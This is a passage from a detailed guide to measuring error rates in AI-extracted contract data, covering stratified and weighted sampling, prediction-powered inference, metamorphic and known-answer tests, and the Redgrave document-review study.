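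Error rates also differ between questions. In the ultrasound study by Li and colleagues, the best model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but 80.0% of free-text fields and 77.3% of fields that required choosing a category. A team that samples single answers should therefore sample each question separately. If it samples whole contracts, every question already gets the same number of checks.

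Contracts within a family rarely need to be grouped by language, because the German and English versions of a template share almost no wording, so the program will separate them. Scan quality and length need only two or three broad classes. If the company changed the software version partway through, the answers from each version form a separate group.

Contract value affects the cost of an error more than its likelihood. If the company has 40 suppliers it can't replace, the team can check all of their contracts and sample the rest. Those contracts then add no sampling error to the estimate.

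Combining all these features produces too many groups. Sixty families, two scan qualities, three lengths and two software versions make 720 combinations, many of which would contain few contracts or none. Grouping by family usually works better, with the other features used to divide the contracts that don't belong to a family.

### Dividing the checks among the groups

The simplest rule is to allocate checks in proportion to size, so a group with a tenth of the answers gets a tenth of the checks. Every answer then has the same chance of selection, and the ordinary error rate needs no weighting. But small families get few checks. With 300 checks for 3,200 answers, a family of five contracts will often get none. Setting a minimum number of checks per group prevents this.

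Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the estimate of the overall error rate as precise as possible for a given number of checks. It gives more checks to groups that are large or whose answers vary more between right and wrong:

n_h = n × N_h × s_h / (sum of N_k × s_k over all groups k)

Here n is the total number of checks, N_h is the number of answers in group h, and s_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the group's standard deviation, where p_h is its expected error rate. Suppose a team wants to check 300 of the 3,200 "not found" answers to the consent question, and a pilot suggests the following error rates.

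| Group | Answers | Expected error rate | Checks in proportion to size | Checks under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic files | 2,400 | 1% | 225 | 164 |
| Good scans | 600 | 4% | 56 | 81 |
| Poor scans | 200 | 20% | 19 | 55 |

To estimate the overall error rate, the team multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of the answers and adds up the results. A simple random sample would need about 430 checks to be as precise as 300 checks under Neyman allocation, but only about 325 to be as precise as 300 checks allocated in proportion to group size. Dividing the answers into groups therefore improves precision only slightly unless the team also checks some groups at a higher rate than others.

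If checks take longer in some groups, the team can divide each N_h × s_h by the square root of the time per check. A group whose contracts take four times as long to read then gets half as many checks as it otherwise would.

Neyman allocation relies on guesses about error rates and gives no checks to a group whose expected rate is zero. This is a serious weakness for contract review, because a template that the AI always misreads may look safe until somebody checks it. The team should therefore set a minimum number of checks for every group and use Neyman allocation only for the rest.

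### Three checks in each of 60 families

Suppose that, among the contracts behind the 3,200 "not found" answers, the text comparison finds ten families of 80 contracts each and 50 families of 32 each. The other 800 answers come from one-off contracts, which resemble no others. The team checks three answers in each of the 60 families, or 180 in all.

If the AI missed the clause in every contract of a family, the three checks will always catch the failure. If it missed the clause in half of them, the chance that all three checks find correct answers is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8, so the chance of catching the failure is 7/8. In general, if a share f of a family's answers is wrong, the chance that k checks find at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The chance is slightly higher in a small family because the checkers never draw the same contract twice.

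| Share of the family's answers that are wrong | Exposed by 3 checks | By 5 checks | By 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

Three checks are therefore enough to find complete failures but not partial ones. A simple random sample of 180 from the same 2,400 answers is less dependable even for complete failures, because it would miss any particular family of 32 answers about 8% of the time and would probably miss about four of the 50 families.

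One miss among the three answers from a family doesn't prove the template caused it. If 0.5% of all answers were wrong for unrelated reasons, 180 checks would turn up about one such error anyway. The team can check several more contracts in that family to see whether the error recurs. It should leave these extra checks out of the estimated error rate, as with other targeted checks.

Checking three contracts from each "family" would mean checking all 800 one-off contracts. Instead, the team can treat them as a single group, or divide them by scan quality, language or length, and draw a random sample. Checking 120 of them brings the total to 300, the same as in the simple random sample described earlier. If all 120 answers were right, there could still be up to about 20 misses among the 800, by the rule of three. Families with only two or three contracts can go into the same group.

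Suppose the checkers find three misses in one family of 80, one miss in a family of 32, and one miss among the 120 one-off contracts. The estimated number of misses is

80 × 3/3 + 32 × 1/3 + 800 × 1/120 = 80 + 10.7 + 6.7 = 97

This is 3.0% of the 3,200 answers. The unweighted rate, 5 in 300, is 1.7%, which is too low because the checkers looked at only about 4% of the family that failed, but between 9% and 15% of the smaller families and the one-off contracts.

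Giving every family the same number of checks makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. If error rates were similar in all the families, the 180 checks would give about the same precision as 150 checks spread in proportion to family size. The usual interval is also unreliable with so few checks per family, because the formula gives a family with three correct answers a variance of zero. The team should combine families into a few larger groups before calculating an interval, or treat the overall rate as approximate. The list of families with errors is more useful than the overall rate.

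### Checking suspicious answers more often

A team can also group answers by how suspicious they look. One sign is a low confidence score, which many models can report with each answer. Another is a different answer from a second model given the same question.

Suppose another model reports a consent clause in 200 of the 3,200 contracts where the AI answered "not found". The checkers review half of these disputed answers and one in 20 of the other 3,000.

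| | Answers | Checked | Misses found | Each miss counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 200 | 100 | 19 | 2 | 38 |
| Undisputed | 3,000 | 150 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 3,200 | 250 | 22 | | 98 |

The estimated elusion rate is 98/3,200, or 3.1%. The raw rate is higher, at 22/250, or 8.8%, because the disputed answers make up 40% of the sample but only about 6% of the list.

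Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, because each result counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) uses the same weights to train models on examples an algorithm has selected, "in order to remove sampling bias". The method works only if every answer has some chance of selection and the team records that chance when it draws the sample. If the checkers had reviewed only disputed answers, they could not have estimated the other 60 misses.

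The 250 checks found 22 misses, 19 of them among the disputed answers, while a simple random sample of the same size would have found about eight. The extra misses help a team that wants to correct errors, but the estimated miss rate is no more precise than a simple random sample would give. Most of the uncertainty comes from the undisputed answers, where the checks found three misses in 150. The exact interval for that group is 0.4% to 5.7%, or 12 to 172 misses. Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate, would put only about 39 of the 250 checks in the disputed group.

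### How well disagreement and confidence predict errors

Two recent medical studies compared suspicious items with random ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim in the answers against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then reviewed 300 of the claims that the smaller model had accepted, and disputed 11. A practising internist checked all 11, along with 89 drawn at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

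Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 undisputed ones (2.2%). The raw error rate is 5%, but weighting by the size of each group lowers it to 3.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Masimov and colleagues write that the raw rate would overstate the errors roughly threefold, but their figures give a factor of about 1.6.

Disputed claims were clearly worth checking, although three errors in 11 claims leave a wide interval for the error rate, from 10% to 57%. But about two thirds of the estimated errors were among the undisputed claims, because there were so many more undisputed claims. The same wrong heart-rate threshold appeared in two answers, so the five errors weren't all independent.

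Disagreement between repeated runs of the same software may also point to errors. Masimov and colleagues ran their system three times. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the errors that a later audit confirmed, and the three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. The true shares are probably lower, because the audit covered only claims that at least one run had flagged. Only 284 of the 606 flagged claims were real errors. A contract team should therefore use disagreement to choose which answers to check, and have a person read the contract to decide whether those answers are right.

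The evidence on confidence scores is weaker. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) studied software that extracts details such as dosages and visit schedules from clinical trial plans. To build their reference answers, they had GPT-5 choose or combine three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models, and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Human experts then reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and 24 chosen at random from the rest. They confirmed 35 of the 40 low-confidence answers and all 24 of the others.

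This points in the expected direction, but if all 64 items had been equally likely to be wrong, all five errors would have fallen among the 40 about 9% of the time. With no errors in 24 checks, the error rate among the rest could be as high as 12%. Babaeipour and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the software, conclude that their reference answers are about as accurate as fully manual ones, but 24 checks are too few to support that.

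Both studies deal with medical text, so a contract team can use their sampling methods but not their error rates. The team can measure for itself how much more often its disputed answers are wrong than its other answers.

### Errors that both models make

Comparing two models can't reveal an error that both make. In the cardiology audit, both models marked one of the five wrong claims as supported by the guidelines. Masimov and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as an independent judge because a different model first checked the claims. But GPT-5.4 had written the answers it was judging, and it saw the same passages as the smaller model. If those passages left out the relevant rule, neither model could have found it.

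The same can happen with contracts. Two models given the same faulty scan will both read "80 days" instead of "30 days", and neither can find a clause in a schedule that nobody uploaded. Models from different companies can also share a weakness. For example, three of the four products in the Vals test missed the same most-favoured-nation clause.

Suppose both models misread the template with 80 contracts from the previous section. All 80 misses would be among the 3,000 undisputed answers. With 150 checks there, the team could expect to find about four. Each would count as 20 misses, so the weighted estimate would still be right on average, but a team that checked only disputed answers would find none. The safest plan is to make three checks in every family, whether or not the models agree, and extra checks on disputed answers.

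### Using the AI's answers to sharpen an estimate

In the methods above, the estimate comes only from answers that people have checked. Prediction-powered inference also uses the AI's answers for the other contracts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the model's predictions for all cases and subtract the average error they find in a random sample:

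estimate = (average of f over all N cases) − (average of f − Y over the n checked cases)

Here f is the model's prediction and Y is the human answer. Suppose the company wants to know how many of its 4,000 contracts have a consent clause. The AI flags 800 of them, or 20%. The checkers read a random sample of 500 contracts and find 5 false extractions and 12 misses. The average of f − Y is (5 − 12)/500, or −1.4%. Subtracting this from 20% gives an estimate of 21.4%, or 856 contracts.

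The interval is narrower when f − Y varies less, and f − Y varies little when the AI is usually right. For the 4,000 contracts, the 95% interval is 21.4% plus or minus 1.96 × √(s²/n), where s² is the variance of f − Y. This gives 19.8% to 23.0%, or about 790 to 920 contracts. With only the human answers for the 500 contracts, the interval would run from about 710 to 1,000. The checkers would have to read about 2,500 contracts to get the narrower interval without the AI's answers.

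The method requires no assumptions about the model's accuracy, but the checked contracts must be a random sample of the population, and the team must not have used them to adjust the model. The human answers must also be correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

Poor predictions can make the interval wider than it would be without them. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ (lambda), which the team estimates from the sample. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the result is close to the ordinary estimate.

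Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when the checked sample is a small part of the whole, the share of checks saved is about equal to the squared correlation between the predictions and the human answers. A squared correlation of 0.5 would save about half the checks. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, reach the same result for comparisons between translation systems and test their approach on six datasets. They warn that the usual confidence intervals may be wrong in small samples, and propose a test that avoids the normal approximation but requires symmetrically distributed errors.

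The saving is large for the number of consent clauses, but much smaller for the elusion rate. Y is now 1 if a "not found" answer is a miss, and f is 1 if another model disputes it. From the quantities that Chen and colleagues give for yes-or-no outcomes, the squared correlation is

p(1 − p)(a + b − 1)² / (q(1 − q)), where q = ap + (1 − b)(1 − p)

Here p is the elusion rate, a is the share of misses that the other model disputes, b is the share of correct answers that it doesn't dispute, and q is the share of all answers that it disputes. The table uses p = 3%.

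| Misses disputed | Correct answers left undisputed | Checks saved |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 95% | 6% |
| 90% | 95% | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 65% |

The top row roughly matches the example with 200 disputed answers. In that case, using the other model without λ would more than double the variance of the estimate. The bottom two rows show how much false alarms matter. When misses are rare, even a few false alarms per hundred correct answers can outnumber the real misses.

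### Choosing the checks with a model

Active statistical inference combines these predictions with unequal chances of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the formula

estimate = average over all cases of f + (Y − f) × ξ/π

Here π (pi) is the chance that the team checks a particular case, and ξ (xi) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For an unchecked case, the formula uses only the prediction. For a checked case, it adds the prediction's error divided by π. If f is zero for every answer in the disputed-answer example, the formula gives the same 98/3,200 as before.

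The best rule makes π proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error. This applies the principle of Neyman allocation to single cases instead of groups. Nobody knows the expected errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès estimate them from earlier data or from the model's own uncertainty. On an opinion survey, census records and protein data, they needed about 70% to 85% fewer human labels than with a random sample that ignored the predictions. Compared with prediction-powered inference on a random sample, they needed about 20% to 25% fewer labels for the survey and the proteins, and more than 60% fewer for the census.

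A contract team shouldn't expect such large savings when looking for rare misses. In the example with 200 disputed answers, the best division of the checks would save about 18% compared with a simple random sample.

The method can also give poor estimates if the model is confident and wrong. Suppose an answer has a 0.5% chance of selection because the model is almost certain about it. If the checkers draw it and it is a miss, it counts as 200 misses. Zrnic and Candès found that sampling guided by a model trained on only ten examples could do worse than uniform random sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also reports noisy estimates and wide intervals when the uncertainty scores are poor.

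One remedy is to mix the model's rule with a uniform one. With 250 checks for 3,200 answers, a uniform rule gives each answer a 7.8% chance of selection. If the team gives the two rules equal weight, every answer has at least a 3.9% chance, and each miss counts as at most about 26 misses.

These methods don't yet fully cover a table with many contract families. With a limited budget and many related tasks, somebody has to decide both how many labels each task gets and which cases to label within it, which *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) describes as an additional challenge. For 60 families, a fixed minimum per family is easier to plan and explain.

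### When a simple random sample is enough

Ahmadia and colleagues, whose validation framework comes from litigation, consider simple random sampling "sufficient and recommended" for most final checks of a document review. They suggest sampling by group only when the team has specific reasons to think that groups behave differently and needs results for particular groups. Their examples include grouping documents by whose files they came from, date range, document type and review method.

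Their view is reasonable if the only aim is to estimate a single error rate for the whole table. As the scan example shows, stratifying with proportional allocation barely improves precision, while unequal allocation adds weights that somebody can get wrong. One simple random sample of contracts can also serve all 25 questions, whereas the contracts with disputed answers differ from question to question.

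But contract review often meets both of their conditions for using strata. The AI reads each template in much the same way every time, which is a specific reason to expect differences between families. The company will also rely on the table for one supplier at a time, so it needs a result for each large supplier as well as an overall rate.

A team can combine the two designs by drawing a simple random sample of 300 from the 3,200 answers, counting how many fall in each family, and adding random checks to any family with fewer than three. With the 60 families above, this would take about 30 extra checks. The number of extra checks depends only on how many a family already had, not on their results, so the team can include every check in the estimate as long as it weights the results by family.

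## Tests that look for a failure directly

A team that suspects a particular kind of failure can test for it directly instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. Such tests often take less work, but they don't measure how common errors are in the whole table.

Whether a test exposes a failure depends on the failure's cause. In the running example, the AI answers "not found" for all 80 contracts based on one supplier's template, although each requires the supplier's consent to a change of control. Suppose clause 14 of the template forbids any "Assignment" without the supplier's consent, and a definition on page 2 extends "Assignment" to a sale of most of the customer's shares. The AI reads the word in its usual sense, the transfer of a contract to somebody else, so it doesn't connect clause 14 with a change of control.

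### Known-answer contracts

In a known-answer contract, lawyers have already established what the clauses say. The team mixes such contracts into a batch, lets the AI process them like any others, and compares its answers with the lawyers'.

To build the set, the team lists the forms that each important clause can take. A consent requirement may have its own heading, sit inside the termination clause, appear only in a side letter, or follow from a definition. The team then looks for two or three contracts with each form, and adds some without the clause to test for false extractions. Earlier due diligence reviews are a good source of contracts. Two lawyers should still read each contract separately and settle any differences, because a wrong reference answer makes a correct AI answer look like a failure. The files should be in their usual condition, so if half of the company's contracts are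 scans, the set needs scans too.

Two full readings of 40 contracts, each 18 pages long, take 120 hours at five minutes a page. That is a lot for one batch, but the team can run the same contracts again after every change to the model or the prompt.

The test set should include clauses that depart from usual practice. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and asked six models to choose the original from four versions of it. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the clause followed the usual market or legal default, but only 59.8% of the time when it went against the default. Predicting a hidden clause is a different task from extracting a visible one, and the study used a language model to label which clauses were unusual. Still, the same bias toward defaults may also lead a model to misread an unusual clause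 that it can see.

Public contracts are a poor choice because a model may have been trained on them. For CUAD, the training data may even include the lawyers' labels.

The test's main weakness is that it covers only the forms somebody listed. It would expose the template failure if the set included a contract that defines "Assignment" in this way, whoever drafted it. Lawyers who work on acquisitions know this form well, so they would probably include one. If every consent clause in the set had the heading "Change of Control", the results would be perfect and the test would miss the template failure.

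A team can plant errors to test an AI that checks the table, just as it can to test human reviewers. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare a table of extracted data with its sources, ten documents on health and planning policy. Claude described the extractions as accurate and suggested small changes. The researchers then changed publication dates and policy types, swapped whole rows and columns, inserted random sentences, and had Claude check the table again.

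Claude detected only 2 of the 39 errors: one of the ten wrong dates and one of the four random sentences. It confirmed the swapped entries as correct and gave page numbers for them. Since it approved the table both with and without the errors, its approval was very weak evidence that the table was correct. The test was small and used a 2024 model, which had to handle several documents and tasks in one prompt. A newer model that checks one answer against one contract may do much better, but a team should plant some errors of its own before relying on it. The team should also check the page numbers the model cites, because they can make a false confirmation look convincing.

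### Altered copies

Another test is to change one thing in a contract and check whether the AI's answer changes as it should. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) presents a tool that applies it to language models with 36 kinds of change. The tool needs no human-labelled answers, because a tester only has to know how each change should affect the answer.

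For contracts, it makes sense to start from a clause that the AI found and a lawyer confirmed, then make several copies, each with one change.

| Change to the copy | Correct answer to the consent question |
|---|---|
| Move the clause to a schedule in the same file | Consent required |
| Rename its heading from "Change of Control" to "General" | Consent required |
| Print the contract and scan it at low resolution | Consent required |
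| Put the requirement into a definition of "Assignment" | Consent required |
| Raise the threshold from 50% to 75% of the shares | Consent required, with the new threshold |
| Replace "consent" with "notice" | "Not found" |
| Delete the clause | "Not found" |

The team should first run the unaltered contract several times, because some products give different answers to the same question. It also has to check each change for side effects. For example, deleting a clause can leave its title in the table of contents, where the AI may still find it. Making seven changes to each of 20 contracts, with one change per copy, produces 140 copies, which take about 23 hours to prepare at ten minutes each. A language model can draft the changes if a lawyer confirms them. In a study by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, people checked a sample of the defects that a model had planted in contracts and accepted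 98.6% of them.

Some changes from general lists may not suit contracts. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes shuffling sentences, which should leave the answer the same. In a contract, a sentence that begins "Subject to the preceding clause" would then refer to the wrong clause. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), a test on financial filings, has two changes that suit contracts better. One simulates the character-recognition errors that arise when people print, sign and scan a contract. The other omits the document, and the model should report that it is missing.

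The change in the fourth row of the table would expose the cause of the template failure. The AI would report the original clause, then answer "not found" once the requirement depended on a definition. The team wouldn't learn from this that 80 contracts have the problem, but they would know to search for contracts that define "Assignment". The other six changes would miss the failure. Inserting an ordinary consent clause into one of the supplier's contracts would also miss it, because the AI would find the new clause and still overlook the old one.

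In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this kind of failure by asking GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 multiple-choice questions about real contracts from CUAD. They designed the questions so that the answer depended on the contract's own definition of a term. Without the definition, the model got 320 wrong. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" meant only the names in an exhibit, but the model answered that the distributor also had to report misuse of a similar name not in the exhibit. With the definition, the model corrected 163 of its errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously got right.

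Their results are useful for deciding what to alter. Software that selected passages for the model included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time, so products that search for passages need this test most. In ordinary clause extraction, adding definitions changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. The problem therefore mainly affects questions about what a clause covers, such as whether a share sale needs consent. The exact error rates are uncertain because a model wrote the questions and the reference answers. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of which other models had disputed, and found 14 invalid or insufficiently supported by the source.

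Wu and Xiao also show why running the same contract again is no substitute for altering it. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 229 errors on questions with an invented vocabulary, and for 93 of them it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

The deleted clause in the last row tests whether the AI relies on the contract or on what such contracts usually say. Arbel and Hoffman tested this in a smaller experiment with three contracts, where models predicted the hidden term correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 60% when the researchers rewrote the rest of the contract to favour the other party but kept the same questions and answer options, so the models had used the text to some extent. But they were still right 68% of the time when given only the contract's title, and for two of the three contracts they did no better with the text than without it. A correct answer about a standard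 term is therefore weak evidence that the AI read the clause.

A good test includes both changes that should affect the answer and changes that shouldn't. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Changes Matter?*, where GPT-5.2 had to name the statutes that applied to Chinese criminal cases. When they changed a legally important fact, the model scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer and 0.69 for naming the right statutes. When they added misleading text that should not have mattered, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, its list of statutes stayed the same in only 6% of cases. Contracts seldom contain text designed to mislead a model, so this problem is probably less severe in contract review.

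The order of information can also affect accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small open models the same maths problems with the sentences in different orders. Average accuracy was 89.5% in the normal order, 76.3% with the steps of each problem shuffled, and 55.1% with the steps of several problems mixed together. The problems were artificial and the models were much weaker than those in current contract software, so these results can't predict what happens when a clause moves to a schedule, but they are a reason to test it.

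### Consistency rules

A consistency rule compares an answer with another answer in the table or with an outside record. If an end date is before the start date, or the table gives a renewal notice period but no renewal term, at least one answer may be wrong. Payment records are useful for checking contract values. If the table values a contract at $34 million and the company pays the supplier $12,000 a year, somebody should read the contract. Counting repeated values also helps, and would have flagged the VA tool's thousand or more contracts at exactly $34 million each.

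The team writes the rules as spreadsheet formulas and applies them to every row. It then reads a few of the contracts each rule flags before going through the rest, because hundreds of alerts from one rule often have a single cause. Running the rules takes almost no effort, and most of the work is checking false alarms. For example, an agreement signed in March can validly take effect in January, and a company may have bought less than a contract allowed. If 2% of the 4,000 contracts trigger an alert and each takes five minutes to check, the follow-up takes about seven hours.

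Portugal has used this method to review applications for public funding. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. GPT-4o extracted names, dates and amounts from the invoices and other documents, software compared them with the claim form, and a reviewer checked any mismatch. In a test on 200 claims, reviewers could skip about 76% of the individual checks, and the system rarely overlooked a real discrepancy. Blurry scans caused problems, and some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after false alerts. A contract team can reduce false alerts by dropping rules that almost never find a real error.

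A rule can't detect a wrong answer that is consistent with everything else, and "not found" conflicts with very little. No date or payment rule would expose the template failure. A rule that contracts from the same template should have the same answer would also miss it, because the AI gave all 80 the same wrong one. That rule is better at finding partial failures, such as when the AI finds the clause in 60 contracts but misses it in 20 others from the same template. An outside record might expose the template failure. If this supplier sent a consent letter during the company's last reorganisation, that letter alone would be reason to question the "not found" answers for its contracts.

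### Word searches among the "not found" answers

A word search checks contracts where the AI didn't report a clause for terms that usually signal one. The team collects these terms from confirmed clauses and from lawyers who know other ways to word the clause, then searches the full text of all 3,200 contracts. A checker reads the passage around each match.

The choice of search terms determines how long the search takes and what it finds. "Control" appears in almost every contract, for example in clauses on quality control or events beyond a party's control. "Change of control" is more selective, but searching for it would miss all 80 of the supplier's contracts, which never use the phrase. Suppose the team adds "majority of the shares", "voting rights" and "ownership", and gets matches in 400 contracts, including all 80. Reading them at three minutes each takes 20 hours, compared with 225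 hours for the full search of 300 randomly chosen contracts.

Even then, a checker could miss the failure, because the match is in the definition on page 2, which doesn't mention consent. The checker has to look up where the contract uses "Assignment". If the team sorts the matches by contract family and reads three from each family first, it will have time to trace such definitions to the clauses that use them.

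A search also fails when a scan has turned "control" into "contro1", when the file has no readable text, or when the contract is in another language. A German contract, for example, would call a change of control a *Kontrollwechsel*. Approximate matching helps with scanning errors because it accepts a wrong letter or two. No word list covers every way of writing a clause, so the AI may still have missed one even if the search finds no matches.

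### Grouping the errors already found

The team can also look for a common cause among errors it has already found. The simplest method is to compare error rates for each recorded feature. Suppose seven of the 300 sampled contracts use the supplier's template.

| Feature | Misses among contracts with the feature | Misses among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's template | 7 of 7 | 2 of 293 |
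| Scanned file | 3 of 90 | 6 of 210 |
| More than 40 pages | 2 of 60 | 7 of 240 |

Only the template makes a clear difference. Reading the seven missed clauses side by side would then reveal the definition. This takes perhaps an hour if the checkers copied each missed clause into their notes, and much longer if they have to find the clauses again.

Automatic slice discovery may find the template even if nobody recorded it. A slice is a group of cases that share some feature, and the software looks for slices with many errors. In a common approach, a language model converts each contract into a list of numbers, so that contracts with similar wording get similar numbers. A program groups similar contracts and calculates the error rate among the checked contracts in each group. People read a few contracts from each of the worst groups to work out what that group has in common. They then check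 more contracts from the same group, because the worst of many groups may have a high error rate by chance.

The supplier's 80 contracts would probably form a compact group because they share most of their text. The software is less likely to find errors that depend on a small detail, such as one unusual definition in contracts that otherwise have little in common. Automatic grouping also had mixed results in the X-ray study described earlier.

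A person can read nine errors, so software is more useful when the team has hundreds of errors across 25 questions. Even counting errors by contract can help. In Arbel and Hoffman's test on 119 contracts, about three quarters of the wrong answers came from just 15 contracts, and for five contracts none of the six models picked the original clause. When the researchers used a model to classify the hidden clauses, it classified all five as reversing the usual default. One let a licensee sublicense its rights to anyone without asking the licensor.

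Grouping depends entirely on the errors that other checks have found. It would miss the template failure if none of the supplier's contracts had been in the sample, which is unlikely for a supplier with 80 contracts but quite possible for one with five.

### Keeping the results out of the error rate

Results from these tests should be counted separately from the random sample. The sample found nine misses in 300 checks, or 3%. Suppose the word search finds 85 misses in its 400 contracts, 80 of them from the template. Adding the two gives 94 misses in 700 checks, or 13.4%, which would mean about 430 misses among the 3,200 answers. The true number is 96. The combined rate is too high because the search selected contracts that were likely to contain the clause.

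Known-answer contracts can instead make the error rate look too low. If the AI reads 150 of them correctly and the team adds them to the sample, the rate falls from 3% to 2%, even though those contracts may not be in the table, and altered copies never are.

A team that combines a targeted check with a random sample has to weight the results, as with the disputed answers in the previous section. Wu and Xiao, for example, divided 6,529 CUAD questions into five bands by expected difficulty and drew 300 at random from each. The two hardest bands contained 23% of the questions but supplied 40% of the sample. The raw error rate was 21.3%, and weighting each band by its size reduced it to 13.2%.

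A similar calculation works for the word search. The checkers read all 400 contracts with a match and found 85 misses, so that group needs no estimate. Suppose 262 of the 300 contracts in the random sample had no match, and one of those 262 was a miss. At that rate, the 2,800 contracts without a match would contain about 11 misses, for a total of about 96.

This works only if the team wrote the word list before it saw the misses in the sample. If the team took the search terms from those nine misses, all nine would match, and the calculation would wrongly give an estimate of zero misses in the other 2,800 contracts. The team would then need a new random sample from those 2,800.

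## Errors made by the people who check

A spot check normally treats the checker's verdict as correct. But a lawyer can overlook a consent clause in a schedule just as the AI did, and the check then confirms a wrong answer. A lawyer can also misread a contract and reject a correct answer. The checker's catch rate is the share of wrong answers they recognise as wrong, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers they reject. A team that knows both rates can correct its estimate of the AI's error rate.

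### The Redgrave study

Human reviewers can miss a lot, as a recent example from litigation shows. In June 2026, the US law firm Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper in which Robert Keeling and three colleagues compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document counted as responsive, meaning a party would have to hand it over, only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a mention of opioids or sales activity wasn't enough, so reviewers had to apply judgement.

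One review used aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from Relativity, and took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time. In the other, a team of 24 worked 1,123 hours over seven business days with Active Learning, Relativity's older software for technology-assisted review. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without seeing how either review had labelled them, and marked 73 as responsive.

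| | AI workflow | Human workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

Finding 64 of the 73 responsive documents gives 88%, and finding 47 gives 64%. The Wilson intervals are 78% to 93% and 53% to 74%, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

The human workflow's own check had indicated a recall of 100%. It was a discard-only test, and it found no responsive documents in its sample of unread ones. Keeling and colleagues, quoted in Forrest's ACEDS article, explain that such a test can't detect responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected, and that the software also learns from those wrong labels. They attribute the 64% to the reviewers, the vendor's quality control and the calibration process together, not to the algorithm alone.

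Several of the parties had a commercial interest in the result. Relativity sells both products and offers the study as a download. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent but doesn't say who paid for it. Keeling is a co-managing partner of Redgrave and summarised the results on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi hosted the data and ran the human review. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant, but Cimplifi also sells AI-assisted reviews. Its director of managed review had praised another of Relativity's AI products in a Relativity press release (2025).

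These concerns are smaller because the human reviewers didn't know they were part of a study, the expert worked blind, and Keeling and colleagues counted close calls against the AI. The human result is harder to generalise, because another team with better instructions might have found far more than 64%. A contract team can still learn from the failed check that if the same people produce both the corrected table and the reference answers for testing it, the test may hide their mistakes.

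### Correction or persuasion

After the blind reading, the expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive and the AI had marked as responsive. This time he could see the AI's reasoning and the passages it cited. He changed ten to responsive, moved six to "borderline" and kept his original decision on the other 135.

Keeling takes this as evidence that the AI can direct an expert to documents worth rechecking. The expert stood by most of his decisions, which Keeling sees as a sign that he didn't simply defer to the software.

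Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, draws two less comfortable conclusions. If the ten changes were right, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, in his blind reading, and the reference answers were about as incomplete as the AI's results. If some of the changes were wrong, fluent reasoning had led him to abandon correct answers. No second expert reviewed the changes, so the study can't show whether he was corrected or merely persuaded. Cameron, lead analyst at the publication Legal IT Insider, has a stake in the subject because he is about to publish an article on how to validate such work.

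Cameron is right about this gap in the study, but he goes too far when he writes that the study observed automation bias. That would require evidence that at least some of the changes were mistakes. A third possible explanation is that the expert changed a few decisions just from rereading the documents, as people often do. Nobody tested this by asking the expert to reread the 151 without the AI's reasoning.

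The main comparison doesn't change either way, because it uses the answers he gave before he saw any reasoning. If all ten changes were right, the AI found 74 of the 83 responsive documents (89% recall), and the human team found 47 to 57 (57% to 69%), depending on how many of the ten it had caught.

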